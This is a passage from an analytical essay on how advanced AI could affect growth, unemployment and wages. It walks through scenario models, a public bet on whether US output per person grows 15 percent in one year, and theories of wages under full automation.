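Raising just one of the three inputs from its modest to its extreme value would leave the gain at about 2 percent. The inputs could well rise together, since a better model can do more tasks, saves more time on each and gives firms more reason to use it. But if AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario and people used it for only 20 percent of what it could do, TFP would rise by 4.8 percent instead of 14.4. That is close to the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which AI can do far more than people use it for.

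GDP rises by more than TFP because firms invest in the machines that do the automated work. In the substantial scenario, TFP is 3.1 percent higher and the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger. The extra capital adds about five percentage points to GDP.

From scenario to scenario, the amount of work that passes from people to machines rises even faster than TFP. After subtracting new tasks, it is 1 percent of all labor in the modest scenario, 7 percent in the substantial and 27 percent in the extreme. That explains why unemployment hardly changes in the modest scenario but roughly triples in the extreme one. The extreme scenario also assumes that displaced workers find it much harder to change occupation, because so many are looking at the same time for jobs that employers have not yet created.

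### Wages inside and outside offices

AI makes electricians no more productive in this model, but it raises the demand for them. Business Today gives the example of construction. If AI speeds up design and permits, developers start more buildings and need more builders. Cheap design can't replace the builders, so their pay rises. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the wage outside cognitive occupations, relative to its path without AI, is

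wage = (total output / employment in those occupations)².

In the extreme scenario, output is 1.324 times what it would have been, and employment in these occupations is about 1.145 times its original level. Dividing the first number by the second and squaring the result gives 1.34, the 33.6 percent wage rise in the table. If no office worker could move into these jobs and output were the same, the wage would rise by 75 percent instead. The barriers that keep office workers unemployed therefore also raise pay for everyone already working as a builder or cleaner.

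Whether cognitive workers lose mainly pay or jobs depends on how quickly employers adjust wages. Korinek and colleagues assume that the cognitive wage moves halfway each year to the level at which everyone could find work. In the extreme scenario, if the wage adjusted immediately, it would be 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If it moved only a tenth of the way each year, it would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of them would be unemployed.

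Even the direction of the change in average pay is uncertain. Korinek and colleagues assume that when the rental price of capital rises by 1 percent, the supply of capital rises by 3 percent. If supply rose by only 1 percent, owners of scarce machines would take more of the gains, and the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2 percent lower than without AI instead of 9.7 percent higher. If investors supplied unlimited capital at the usual return, the average wage would be 30 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues had no direct measurement of how strongly the supply of AI capital responds to its rental price. They chose half of a published long-run estimate, partly because companies can build computing capacity within a year or two.

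In the extreme scenario, workers' total pay is almost the same as it would have been without AI. GDP is 32.4 percent higher, but workers receive 45.2 percent of it instead of 60 percent. Their total pay therefore equals 59.8 percent of what GDP would have been without AI. Income from capital is 81 percent higher. The total pay of cognitive workers falls by 31 percent, but higher pay outside offices roughly offsets this.

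The model probably understates what individual workers would lose. It assumes that a displaced analyst who finds work as an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. In past studies, displaced workers who found new jobs typically earned 10 to 20 percent less than before, and those who changed occupation lost the most.

AI Frontiers suggests using wages to test who is right. If pay falls for copywriters but holds up for nurses, teachers and tradespeople, that would support Acemoglu's view that hard tasks are difficult to automate. Tradespeople's pay is a weak test, because it would also hold up in the extreme scenario, where it rises most. Pay for nurses and teachers would be more informative, because Acemoglu's view implies that their work is hard to automate, while Korinek and colleagues put them in the group whose pay falls.

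### What the public's answers imply

Korinek and colleagues used the August survey of 10,980 US adults to see which scenario the public's expectations resemble. Respondents answered questions on five of the model's inputs. On capability, they estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing routine business emails, which 53 percent thought AI could already do that well, to making a Nobel-level discovery.

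The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030. People would use it for 40 percent of the work it could do, and it would save about a third of the time on a suitable task. About half of its use would be automation. A worker displaced by AI would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with three months for a normal job search.

Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment at 4.6 percent. The middle half of the GDP gains ranged from 3 to 19 percent. Much of this spread comes from answers about how much time AI saves. About 30 percent of respondents thought AI saved no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent thought it at least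 halved the time. For those who answered that it saved none, the model produces no direct gain in TFP, however capable or widely used they expected AI to be.

The list of tasks may also have made the public look more optimistic about AI than it is. Six tasks out of eight corresponds to 71 percent of cognitive work. But when the survey asked people in cognitive occupations about their own jobs, the median answer was that AI would be able to do 27 percent of their work by 2030. Using that figure would lower the share of all tasks AI can affect to 17 percent, below even the modest scenario. With the other median answers unchanged, the approximate gain in TFP would fall from 4.6 to 1.8 percent.

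### What the scenarios leave out

Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for their scenarios, so being in the middle does not make the substantial scenario a central forecast. The model also leaves out several forces that could change the results in different directions.

Robots are the scenarios' most important omission for wages. The 33.6 percent wage rise outside offices depends on AI not doing physical work. If good robots arrived before 2030, output could grow even faster, but builders and drivers would face the same competition as analysts, and displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into.

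The model also assumes that someone buys everything the economy can produce. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that people who lose their jobs normally spend less, which leads to further layoffs. The danger would be greatest in the extreme scenario, where workers have no more to spend in total than they would without AI. The owners of capital would then have to spend or invest nearly all of the extra income. A slump in demand could leave both output and employment lower than the table shows.

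Politics is missing too. Brown mentions opposition to data centers and demands for a pause in AI development, either of which could slow the technology. A loss of more than a fifth of cognitive jobs in three and a half years would probably strengthen both.

The model includes only a weak form of AI research feedback. A larger economy spends more on research, but by 2030 this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent in the extreme scenario. Better AI does not lead to better AI within the model, so any such effect has to be in the inputs already. Business Today reports that, according to Anthropic, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Charles Jones and Korinek, who both worked on the model, have published different accounts of what fuller feedback could do, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes. Jones, with Chris Tonetti, finds that tasks still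 done by people slow growth. Korinek, with Tom Davidson and others, finds that growth could accelerate without limit despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Anthropic's institute chose the inputs, and the measure of what AI can affect in 2026 comes from how people use Claude. The results do little to promote the company, though. Mediafax's *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic* (in Romanian) notes that total unemployment in the extreme scenario is within the 10 to 20 percent range that Dario Amodei had warned about. Readers who distrust the inputs can enter their own in an online version of the model, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, but it also leaves out recessions, policy responses and catastrophic risks.

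## A bet on whether US output per person will grow 15 percent in one year

In August 2026 five people bet a total of $300,000 on how fast the US economy will grow. The philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen put up $60,000. They win if real GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent in any one-year period up to the end of 2033. The economist Ben Moll and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 and win if it doesn't. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which sets out the terms, doesn't require AI to be the cause. US output per person last grew that fast in the early 1940s, when arms production put idle workers and factories back to work.

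### The odds and the rules

Someone who stakes $1 on fast growth gains $4 if it happens and loses $1 if it doesn't. If *p* is the chance of fast growth, the expected gain is

4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1,

which is zero when *p* is 20 percent. That is the break-even probability, and neither side has to believe it. MacAskill's side should think the chance is higher than 20 percent, and Moll's side should think it is lower.

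The bettors adjust the stakes for inflation, but money might still be worth less to them in a much richer country. If an extra dollar were worth half as much after explosive growth, the break-even probability would be 33 percent. An earlier bet dealt with this problem by setting the stakes in shares. In Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Matthew Barnett bet $2,000 against $500 worth of the S&P 500 on whether world output would grow 30 percent in a year by 2043.

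Moll and MacAskill's bet measures growth from the previous peak, the highest quarterly figure recorded at least a year before the quarter in question. Suppose a recession cuts output per person from 100 to 88, and a year later it reaches 102. It has grown 16 percent from the low point but only 2 percent from the peak, so Moll and Ho would still be winning. Moll added this rule so that a rebound like the one after Covid-19 would not count. MacAskill added a rule that only human beings count as people, in case statisticians ever include AI systems in the population.

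The bet settles as soon as the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes a qualifying figure. But if the figure is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the bettors wait for the bureau's third estimate. They might need that rule even in the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, where total growth of 15.4 percent would be about 15 percent per person.

### Growth when machines can replace workers

Moll agrees with his opponents that explosive growth is possible in theory. Moll and Imas (2026) point out in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that a slightly extended version of the growth model taught to undergraduates can produce it.

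A country normally can't grow fast for long just by investing. If a firm doubles its machines but keeps the same number of workers, output less than doubles, and each further machine adds less. Investment can't produce more workers, who take about 20 years to raise and educate. But if machines can do all the work that people do, investment can expand the whole workforce, and doubling the machines doubles output.

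In that economy, the capital stock grows by whatever people save and invest, minus what wears out. Output grows at the same rate:

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation.

Suppose people save 25 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. If a dollar of capital produces $0.29 of output a year, growth is 0.25 × 0.29 − 0.05, or about 2 percent. If it produces $0.80, growth is 0.25 × 0.80 − 0.05, or 15 percent. So full automation alone isn't enough for MacAskill to win the bet, because capital also has to become nearly three times as productive.

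Whether US output per person will grow 15 percent in one year depends largely on what it costs to build a machine that can replace a worker. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the cost of the computing hardware at about $15,000 per worker, assuming that AI software becomes as efficient as the human brain. The table applies the saving and depreciation rates above to the paper's model.

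| Cost of one AI worker | Output per dollar of capital | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $0.30 | 2.5% |
| $37,000 | $0.80 | 15% |
| $15,000 | $1.50 | 33% |

The $15,000 figure assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Erdil and Besiroglu note that at 10¹⁶ operations, which is also plausible, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices (first row of the table). They also expected hardware prices to halve every two and a half years, which would cut $150,000 to about $37,000 in five years. Robots would be an additional cost.

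AI chips also wear out or become obsolete much faster than buildings do. If all capital lost 30 percent of its value a year, growth in the last row would be only 8 percent. Saving 40 percent of output, as some East Asian countries have done, would bring growth back to 30 percent. AI might raise saving by making investment more profitable, or lower it because people who expect to be rich soon have less reason to save.

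*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, objects that the model depends on output rising exactly in proportion to capital. If land or minerals are scarce, doubling the machines will slightly less than double output, and growth will gradually fade.

### Adding automated research

Erdil and Besiroglu can answer the knife-edge objection if machines also do research, because new ideas can make up for scarce land. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, finds that for most of history, new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up. This cycle ended around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy could build more AI systems to do research.

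But ideas are getting harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation cites research showing that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years, or increase it by about 5.5 percent a year, to keep growth in output per person constant. Automated research would therefore speed up growth only if total research effort grew faster than that.

Erdil and Besiroglu put both forces into one condition. Let *β* be the percentage by which output rises when the economy has 1 percent more machines, and *r* the percentage by which TFP eventually rises when it has 1 percent more research. Growth accelerates if

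*β* + *r* > 1.

The best estimate of *r* for the US economy is about 0.32. If scarce land reduced *β* to 0.9, the sum of the two would be 1.22 and growth would still accelerate, but if *β* were 0.6, the sum would be 0.92 and growth would fade. But the estimate of *r* is based on research by people, and nobody knows whether it will hold for research by machines.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides research into sectors that help each other. For example, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of tasks in other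 sectors leads within six years to a singularity, in which output grows without limit.

If AI companies fully automated software research in 2027, as the *AI 2027* forecasters now think likely, six years later would be 2033, the last year of the bet. Growth would pass 15 percent some time before the singularity.

Explosive growth can require relatively little automation. In one version of the model in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column by Davidson and his coauthors, automating 8 percent of tasks across the economy doubles growth, and automating 13 percent makes it explosive. Automating tasks in hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating tasks in producing ordinary goods. But the 13 percent figure assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means that tasks people still do hold back output much less than economists usually expect.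 If those tasks hold back output more, explosive growth depends on how fast automation spreads.

### What the GATE model predicts

*GATE* (2025), a technical paper from Epoch AI, connects computing power to the whole economy. In its model, investment pays for chips and better software, which let AI do more tasks and supply more virtual workers. These workers raise output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips.

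Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that world growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI that can do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent of tasks.

Potlogea and Ho then made the model more pessimistic in three ways at once. They assumed that AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, that investors doubt AI will ever do more than 30 percent of tasks, and that displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth was still 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks. That is as fast as the quickest East Asian booms, but MacAskill would lose the bet because it is below 15 percent.

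Some of GATE's output is hard to believe. The standard version predicted 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also calculated that the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The model assumes that a single planner invests whatever will maximize people's consumption over time, while real investors face competitors, regulators and uncertain demand. It also leaves out the time firms take to adopt AI and the difficulty of building robots. But it omits technical progress outside AI too, which would raise growth.

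### Whether automation can be fast and economy-wide

Moll and Imas think growth of 4 to 5 percent is a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and say even that would be massive. They suggest guessing how much richer people will be in 15 years before guessing a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time would take growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich would take 16.6 percent.

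This exercise counts more against decades of explosive growth than against the bet, which requires only one year of such growth. If growth climbed from 2 percent to 3, 5, 8, 11 and then 15 percent, output per person would be 52 percent higher after the six years, a large increase but far less than tenfold.

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that must all hold for growth to reach double digits soon. One is that AI automates work quickly across the whole economy. With the elasticity in GATE, making 30 percent of tasks free and unlimited would raise output about 2.5 times if every displaced worker moved to the remaining tasks. Growth would average 20 percent a year if this took five years, but less than 5 percent if it took 20.

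Moll and Imas also reject the comparison between AI and a million new workers arriving in the economy. New workers can do physical work, hold professional licenses and spend their wages, which copies of an AI model can't do, at least without robots and changes in the law.

The best reply is that the gains would be so large that firms and governments could not resist them for long. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of Britain, which tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines and blueprints anyway from the 1780s on, and by the 1840s Parliament had judged the bans futile and repealed them. But Erdil and Besiroglu asked whether explosive growth would happen this century, and put the odds at about even. A ten-year delay would hardly change their answer, but it would almost certainly win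 the bet for Moll.

### Whether people keep spending on what machines make

Fast growth in one part of the economy raises the total only if people spend a lot on that part. Real GDP growth is roughly the average of the growth rates of different goods and services, weighted by spending. Suppose output grows by 50 percent a year in automated industries and by 2 percent everywhere else. Automated industries then need 27 percent of all spending to bring total growth to 15 percent:

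0.27 × 50 + 0.73 × 2 = 15.

Automated goods may make up a smaller share of the economy as automation improves. If automation cuts their prices by 30 percent and people buy 20 percent more, spending on them falls by 16 percent. The economist Benjamin Jones uses corn as an example. In 2018 a single combine harvester in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds in 12 hours. Farming was once about half of US output and is now a couple of percent, largely because farmers became so productive.

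Moll and Imas expect spending to move toward whatever remains scarce, including messy jobs that AI can't fully take over, physical inputs such as land, and what they call relational goods. As Imas explained to Patel in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, people value relational goods, such as ballet performances, partly because a human is involved, so machines by definition can't make more of them.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people want far more than they have. Raising everyone to the living standard of the richest people in their country would multiply output many times, and would require no new technology if resources were plentiful. But rich people spend much of their money on well-located houses and other people's attention, and machines can't easily produce more of either. Patel made a stronger objection to Imas, arguing that machines might build factories and do research on a huge scale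 with hardly any human involvement. Building factories and research labs counts toward GDP as investment, so output could grow very fast even if consumers spent a growing share of their income on each other's services.

AI could also make people much better off without raising GDP growth to 15 percent. Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues that real GDP tracks prosperity well between countries and over a few years, but poorly between different paths that technology might take. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, he says that if people could learn which of two futures would happen by 2046, they should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth. So Moll could win the bet even if AI cures many diseases. He and Imas acknowledge that GDP may miss some of the benefits.

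### Buyers, investment and cyberattacks

Another of the five assumptions is that someone buys the extra output and firms invest to produce it, even though displaced workers would have less to spend. The usual reply is that owners would spend or invest the income workers lose, and that investing would probably be very profitable in a fast-growing economy. This reply holds only if owners expect to sell what the new machines will make, so fear of a slump could lead them to invest less and cause a slump. Governments could also support demand by taxing profits and paying the money out to households.

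The investment the models assume may be harder to achieve than demand for the output. Even in the version of GATE with cautious investors and developers who capture only part of the benefit, AI investment starts at 15 percent of world output. US companies spend about 2.5 percent of US GDP on data centers. Power stations and chip factories also take years to build.

Moll and Imas also say that AI must not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value. Baksy and Caratelli estimate that cyber risk already lowers total output by 1.7 percent, partly because it discourages people from starting firms. If that loss doubled in one year, growth of 16 percent would become 14 percent. That would change the bet's outcome only if growth were otherwise close to 15 percent. An attack that shut down banks or power grids for weeks could do far more damage, and attackers would have more targets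 if software ran most of the economy. But defenders can use the same AI to find and fix weaknesses first, so better AI doesn't necessarily mean larger losses.

### Whether automated research makes technology explode

The last assumption is that AI makes technology improve explosively by automating research. The best evidence for this so far is METR's finding that AI caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets a higher standard for what it calls self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without growth in staff or computing power from outside. Anthropic was adding chips during the period METR studied, so the finding does not meet that standard.

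Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50 percent chance that better software alone could sustain acceleration once AI research is automated, compared with about 65 percent for better chip technology alone and 80 percent for producing more chips. The software feedback loop could start soonest but is the least likely to keep going, and the two chip loops need factories.

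*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) casts doubt on an assumption in most models of the software loop, that making AI researchers cheaper to run is as good as making them better, since a company can run more of them. That assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. If no number of students could, cheaper copies won't be enough, and AI will also have to learn the tasks that only the best researchers can do now.

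Even explosive progress in software might not show up in GDP for years, because new products still need testing and factories. Davidson and colleagues partly allow for this by giving each sector its own rate of diminishing returns, and their six-year simulation assumes only a little automation outside software. Moll and Imas do not dispute that AI capabilities are exploding, but they think the economy will respond only after long and unpredictable delays.

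### Charles Jones on past automation

The idea that bottlenecks could keep AI from causing explosive growth goes back to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which Charles Jones and Benjamin Jones wrote with Philippe Aghion. They showed that growth can stay steady even when machines do nearly all tasks in both research and production.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, looked for bottlenecks in the history of the US economy. They found that on any given task, machines improve at least three percentage points a year faster than people do, so firms gain by moving tasks from people to machines. Better machines help little unless they also take over more kinds of work. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity between then and 2023 would not have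 happened.

When Jones and Tonetti project these patterns forward, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. They also tried a more extreme assumption, that AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has. Income then becomes infinite, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks.

They had no direct record of when firms automated each task, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate it, a step they call "heroic". Coey makes a deeper criticism in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, arguing that nothing in the model is specific to AI and that a growth economist would have recognized all its parts ten years ago. Past machines took over one kind of task at a time, and each kind required its own engineering effort. A general AI could learn many kinds at once, and data from before it existed can't show how fast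 it would learn them.

### Benjamin Jones on the historical evidence

Davidson's 2021 report noted that growth once rose tenfold, from about 0.3 percent a year to 3 percent, so another tenfold rise to 30 percent had a precedent. Benjamin Jones replied in a review of the report that the ratio depends almost entirely on the starting rate, which is tiny and uncertain. If early growth was 0.03 percent, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the rise was infinite. History reliably shows only that growth can increase by about three percentage points.

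Davidson answered with an imaginary debate set in 1600. An economist who trusted only increases in percentage points would have seen growth rise by about 0.3 points at most, and so would have wrongly dismissed 3 percent growth as absurd. Davidson accepted that the tenfold argument is weaker than he had thought, but still considers it a reason not to rule out 30 percent growth before looking at how it might happen.

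To reach 15 percent, annual growth would have to rise by about 13 percentage points, or a little over sevenfold. That rise would be unprecedented by Jones's measure but unremarkable by Davidson's. By either measure, though, the earlier acceleration took generations, and the bet gives AI seven years. The wartime boom of the 1940s was fast enough, but it depended on idle workers and factories, and the United States now has few of either.

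Jones also doubts that adding machines would do much to improve many of the things people want. Self-driving cars could replace every driver without getting anyone across town sooner, because travel time depends on traffic and how fast cars can go. To make the trip much shorter, someone would have to invent a faster way to travel. AI might do that, but inventors need experiments as well as ideas. If a theory can be tested only with a larger particle collider, even a brilliant AI has to wait for people or robots to build one.

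### What would count as evidence before 2033

Many arguments for explosive growth are about what happens after AI can do most work, so accepting them isn't enough to take MacAskill's side. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu gave a 65 percent chance of explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of tasks, and the economist Matt Clancy gave 10 to 20 percent. Someone who agrees with Besiroglu would need to also think this automation has at least a 31 percent chance of coming early enough to take MacAskill's side, because 0.65 × 0.31 is 20 percent. Someone who agrees with Clancy should side with Moll almost regardless of when AI arrives.

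GDP growth will be an ambiguous guide for a few years. If growth in output per person rose from 2 percent in late 2026 to 15 percent in late 2033, doubling at regular intervals, it would pass 4 percent in 2029 and 8 percent in 2031. Growth of 4 or 5 percent in 2029 would therefore fit both Moll and Imas's baseline and the path to 15 percent. Growth of 8 percent in 2031 would be hard to reconcile with their baseline. If growth was still near 2 percent in 2030, MacAskill's side would need a very sudden jump, although in models with strong feedback most of the acceleration does come at the end.

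Output per unit of capital could show sooner which view is right. A construction boom that doesn't replace much labor adds capital faster than output, so the ratio falls. If machines are taking over work cheaply enough for explosive growth, the ratio should climb from around 0.3 toward 0.8. Moll's opponents should also expect investment to grow as a share of GDP and progress to speed up in fields such as chip manufacturing and robotics, where researchers depend on physical experiments.

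If Moll and Imas are right, prices will fall quickly for whatever AI produces, spending will shift toward housing, care and other things that machines can't make more of, and firms will use AI for much less work than it could do. The most informative evidence in their favor would be growth still below 5 percent after a highly capable AI had been available at a low price for several years. The clearest evidence against them would be cheap robots doing ordinary physical work in large numbers by about 2030, because that would remove many of the bottlenecks they expect to slow the economy.

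## Wages and public income if machines can do all work

Even if MacAskill's side wins the bet on explosive growth, most workers might not get richer. When machines can do every job, pay depends on what it costs to replace a person with a machine, and the rest of the income goes to whoever owns the machines. Economists disagree about whether wages would be higher or lower than today's, but in most of their models wages become a tiny share of national income. That would be a serious problem for governments, which now get most of their revenue from taxing wages.

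### Wages set by the cost of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), by a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic, gives the clearest account of the long run. It assumes that people eventually learn how to do every kind of work with computers, though not necessarily cheaply, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit. Computing power here includes the energy and machinery needed for physical work.

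Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only if that work expands or becomes ever more valuable. Work can be a bottleneck even if machines can already do it. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, and doing science. He calls other work supplementary, because the economy can grow indefinitely with a fixed amount of it. This might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and even the work of judges.

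Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. Suppose they did everything except repair power lines. As the rest of the economy grew, it would need more repairs, and the pay of the few people who could do them would rise without limit. The computing needed to replace a repairer might be very expensive, but its cost wouldn't rise in the same way, so firms would eventually automate repairs too. Supplementary work can stay with people because its price never rises far enough to make automation worthwhile.

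Restrepo argues that people can't keep bottleneck jobs to themselves, although the theory of comparative advantage seems to imply that they would keep some. Under that theory, two countries can gain from specializing even if one is better at everything. But Restrepo points out that the number of machines keeps growing while the number of people doesn't, so people alone can't supply enough of an essential service for an ever larger economy. They can still do part of the work alongside machines.

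From then on, an hour of human work is worth the computing it saves:

wage = value of a unit of computing × units needed to do an hour of the job.

People in supplementary jobs earn less than this, since otherwise employers would replace them.

If a bookkeeper earns $40 an hour and the computing needed to do her job costs $100 an hour, her employer keeps her. If the computing cost falls by 30 percent a year, it reaches $40 in about two and a half years. After that, she can't earn more than the computing costs, so her wage halves about every two years.

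How much she can buy depends on which other prices fall. The table shows what share of her previous purchases she could still afford in three cases.

| Computing cost and wage per hour | All prices fall with computing | 30% of spending is on land, which gets no cheaper | Only her job gets cheaper to automate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $20 | 100% | 77% | 50% |
| $10 | 100% | 53% | 25% |
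| $5 | 100% | 32% | 13% |

Restrepo's long-run result resembles the first case. Once machines make everything, cheaper computing lowers the price of goods as much as it lowers wages, so real wages settle at a fixed level above zero. A particular worker can still lose badly, as the last column shows, because better bookkeeping software, for example, cuts a bookkeeper's wage without making her groceries cheaper.

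Labor's share of income tends to zero even when wages hold steady, because output keeps growing with the supply of computing. If one virtual worker does as much as one person, then

labor share = people / (people + virtual workers).

With three billion people working, the share would fall to 50 percent once there were three billion virtual workers and to 1 percent once there were 300 billion. If the stock of chips kept growing at the pace described earlier and AI software became as efficient as the brain, the share would reach those levels around 2033 and 2038. But 300 billion chips like Nvidia's H100 would use more than 100 times as much electricity as the world generates, so the share would probably reach 1 percent much later unless chips became far more efficient.

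### Whether workers as a group could lose

Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a place without AI and produced things the old way. They would earn what they used to. If they had been earning less in the AI economy, their move would raise total output. But Restrepo assumes that competitive markets already make output as large as possible, so they can't have been earning less.

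This argument's weak point is its starting economy, which has workers but no computing or other capital. Real workers use trucks, buildings and machine tools. A group that left the AI economy would have to rent these, and owners might charge much more once they could earn high returns from robots instead.

Trammell and Korinek show how this could push wages down. In their example, some capital is robots that work alone and the rest is equipment that people use. When robots become more productive, investors shift money into them, which leaves workers with less equipment. If equipment owners receive a third of the income in the part of the economy where people work, productivity there has to grow more than half as fast as robot productivity to keep wages from falling.

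In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) treat wages as the result of two opposing forces. Automation lowers pay by crowding people into the remaining tasks, while investment makes those tasks more valuable by supplying more machines for the automated ones. Whether wages rise or fall depends on how fast machines take over tasks and whether any remain for people.

| Scenario | Tasks left to people | What happens to wages |
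|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by about 1% a year | Rise with output, by about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | None after year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | None after year 5 | Collapse around year 3 |
| Burst of automation | Shrink fast, then slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse before machines can do everything because there are eventually too many people for the remaining tasks. Some then have to compete directly with machines, and that competition sets everyone's pay. With capital at its starting level, this would happen once machines could do 82 percent of tasks, up from 61 percent at the beginning. The model's starting values imply that, at their lowest, wages are about 64 percent below their initial level.

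This result is compatible with Restrepo's. The lowest wage in Korinek and Suh's model is what people would earn without machines, and Restrepo argues that wages would not fall below that same level. So even if he is right, wages could fall far below what people earn today.

The size of the collapse is very uncertain, however. Trammell and Korinek point out that the same historical data fit models that predict quite different wages after full automation. The data show how people and machines work together, but not how much a person would produce in direct competition with machines that don't exist yet.

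Restrepo finds that how wages change during automation depends on what limits it. If computing is scarce, firms automate the tasks that need the least computing first, and total wages rise smoothly. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, pay can jump or drop suddenly, and workers take a large cut when machines learn the last task that only those workers could do. An hour of writing by a leading model already costs far less than a professional's hourly wage, so missing abilities seem to limit the automation of office work more than cost does. This suggests that pay for office work is more likely to change suddenly than smoothly.

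### Forces that could support or reduce wages

Average pay can rise even as labor's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that automation that lowers this share would raise the average wage in all 12 industrialized countries they studied. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the share would raise wages by 2.4 percent. They attribute about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

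I would not rely much on these estimates. Autor and Kausik assume competitive markets, and they acknowledge that a fall in labor's share caused by companies' market power would lower wages. Their result also depends on the unit of measurement, because the calculation uses the logarithm of capital per hour of work in dollars. If the same capital were measured in thousands of dollars, the logarithm would be negative and, with the other numbers unchanged, the calculation would show a falling share lowering wages. The general point still holds, but the data come from decades when production still required people, and wages must eventually fall if the share gets close enough to zero.

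Demand for human company and skill could keep labor's share of income above zero. Trammell and Korinek list childcare, sports, the arts, religious services and the supervision of AI as work that people might want other people to do. They note that Americans still spend a lot on horses, long after cars replaced them for transport. If people always spent 10 percent of their income on such work, labor's share couldn't fall below 10 percent. Even at that share, total pay would exceed today's once output was more than six times as large.

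Restrepo doubts that a preference for a human touch will protect many jobs. He asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked that touch. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where people mainly want the result, but less so for a football match. Societies could also reserve some jobs for people by law. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything.

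Scarce land, minerals and energy would make things worse for workers. In Korinek and Suh's model, if a fixed resource earns 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, where they would otherwise rise forever. The resource limits how much new machines can add to output, so investment eventually can't keep up with automation.

Physical limits on energy are still distant. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income at less than 5 percent, and the sunlight reaching the ground carries more than 5,000 times as much energy as the world uses. But well-located land could become expensive much sooner, as the table for the bookkeeper suggests. In Restrepo's model, wages and land income combined would still not fall, but that would help only people who own land.

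### Wages in early industrial Britain

Britain's Industrial Revolution shows how long wages can lag behind output. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Other historians, including Gregory Clark, find faster wage growth, which would make the gap smaller.

Allen's explanation resembles the race in Korinek and Suh's model. New technology made capital very profitable, but Britain had too little of it, so the income of capital owners grew much faster than wages. The owners invested their profits in more mills and railways, and eventually there was enough capital to raise wages too. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose by 123 percent and output per worker by 90 percent.

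The lag in wages lasted 60 years, longer than most working lives, so the later gains came too late for many of the workers who had lost out. Wages caught up because the new factories needed people to run them. Machines that could also run the factories would remove the main reason to expect wages to recover again.

### What wages pay for

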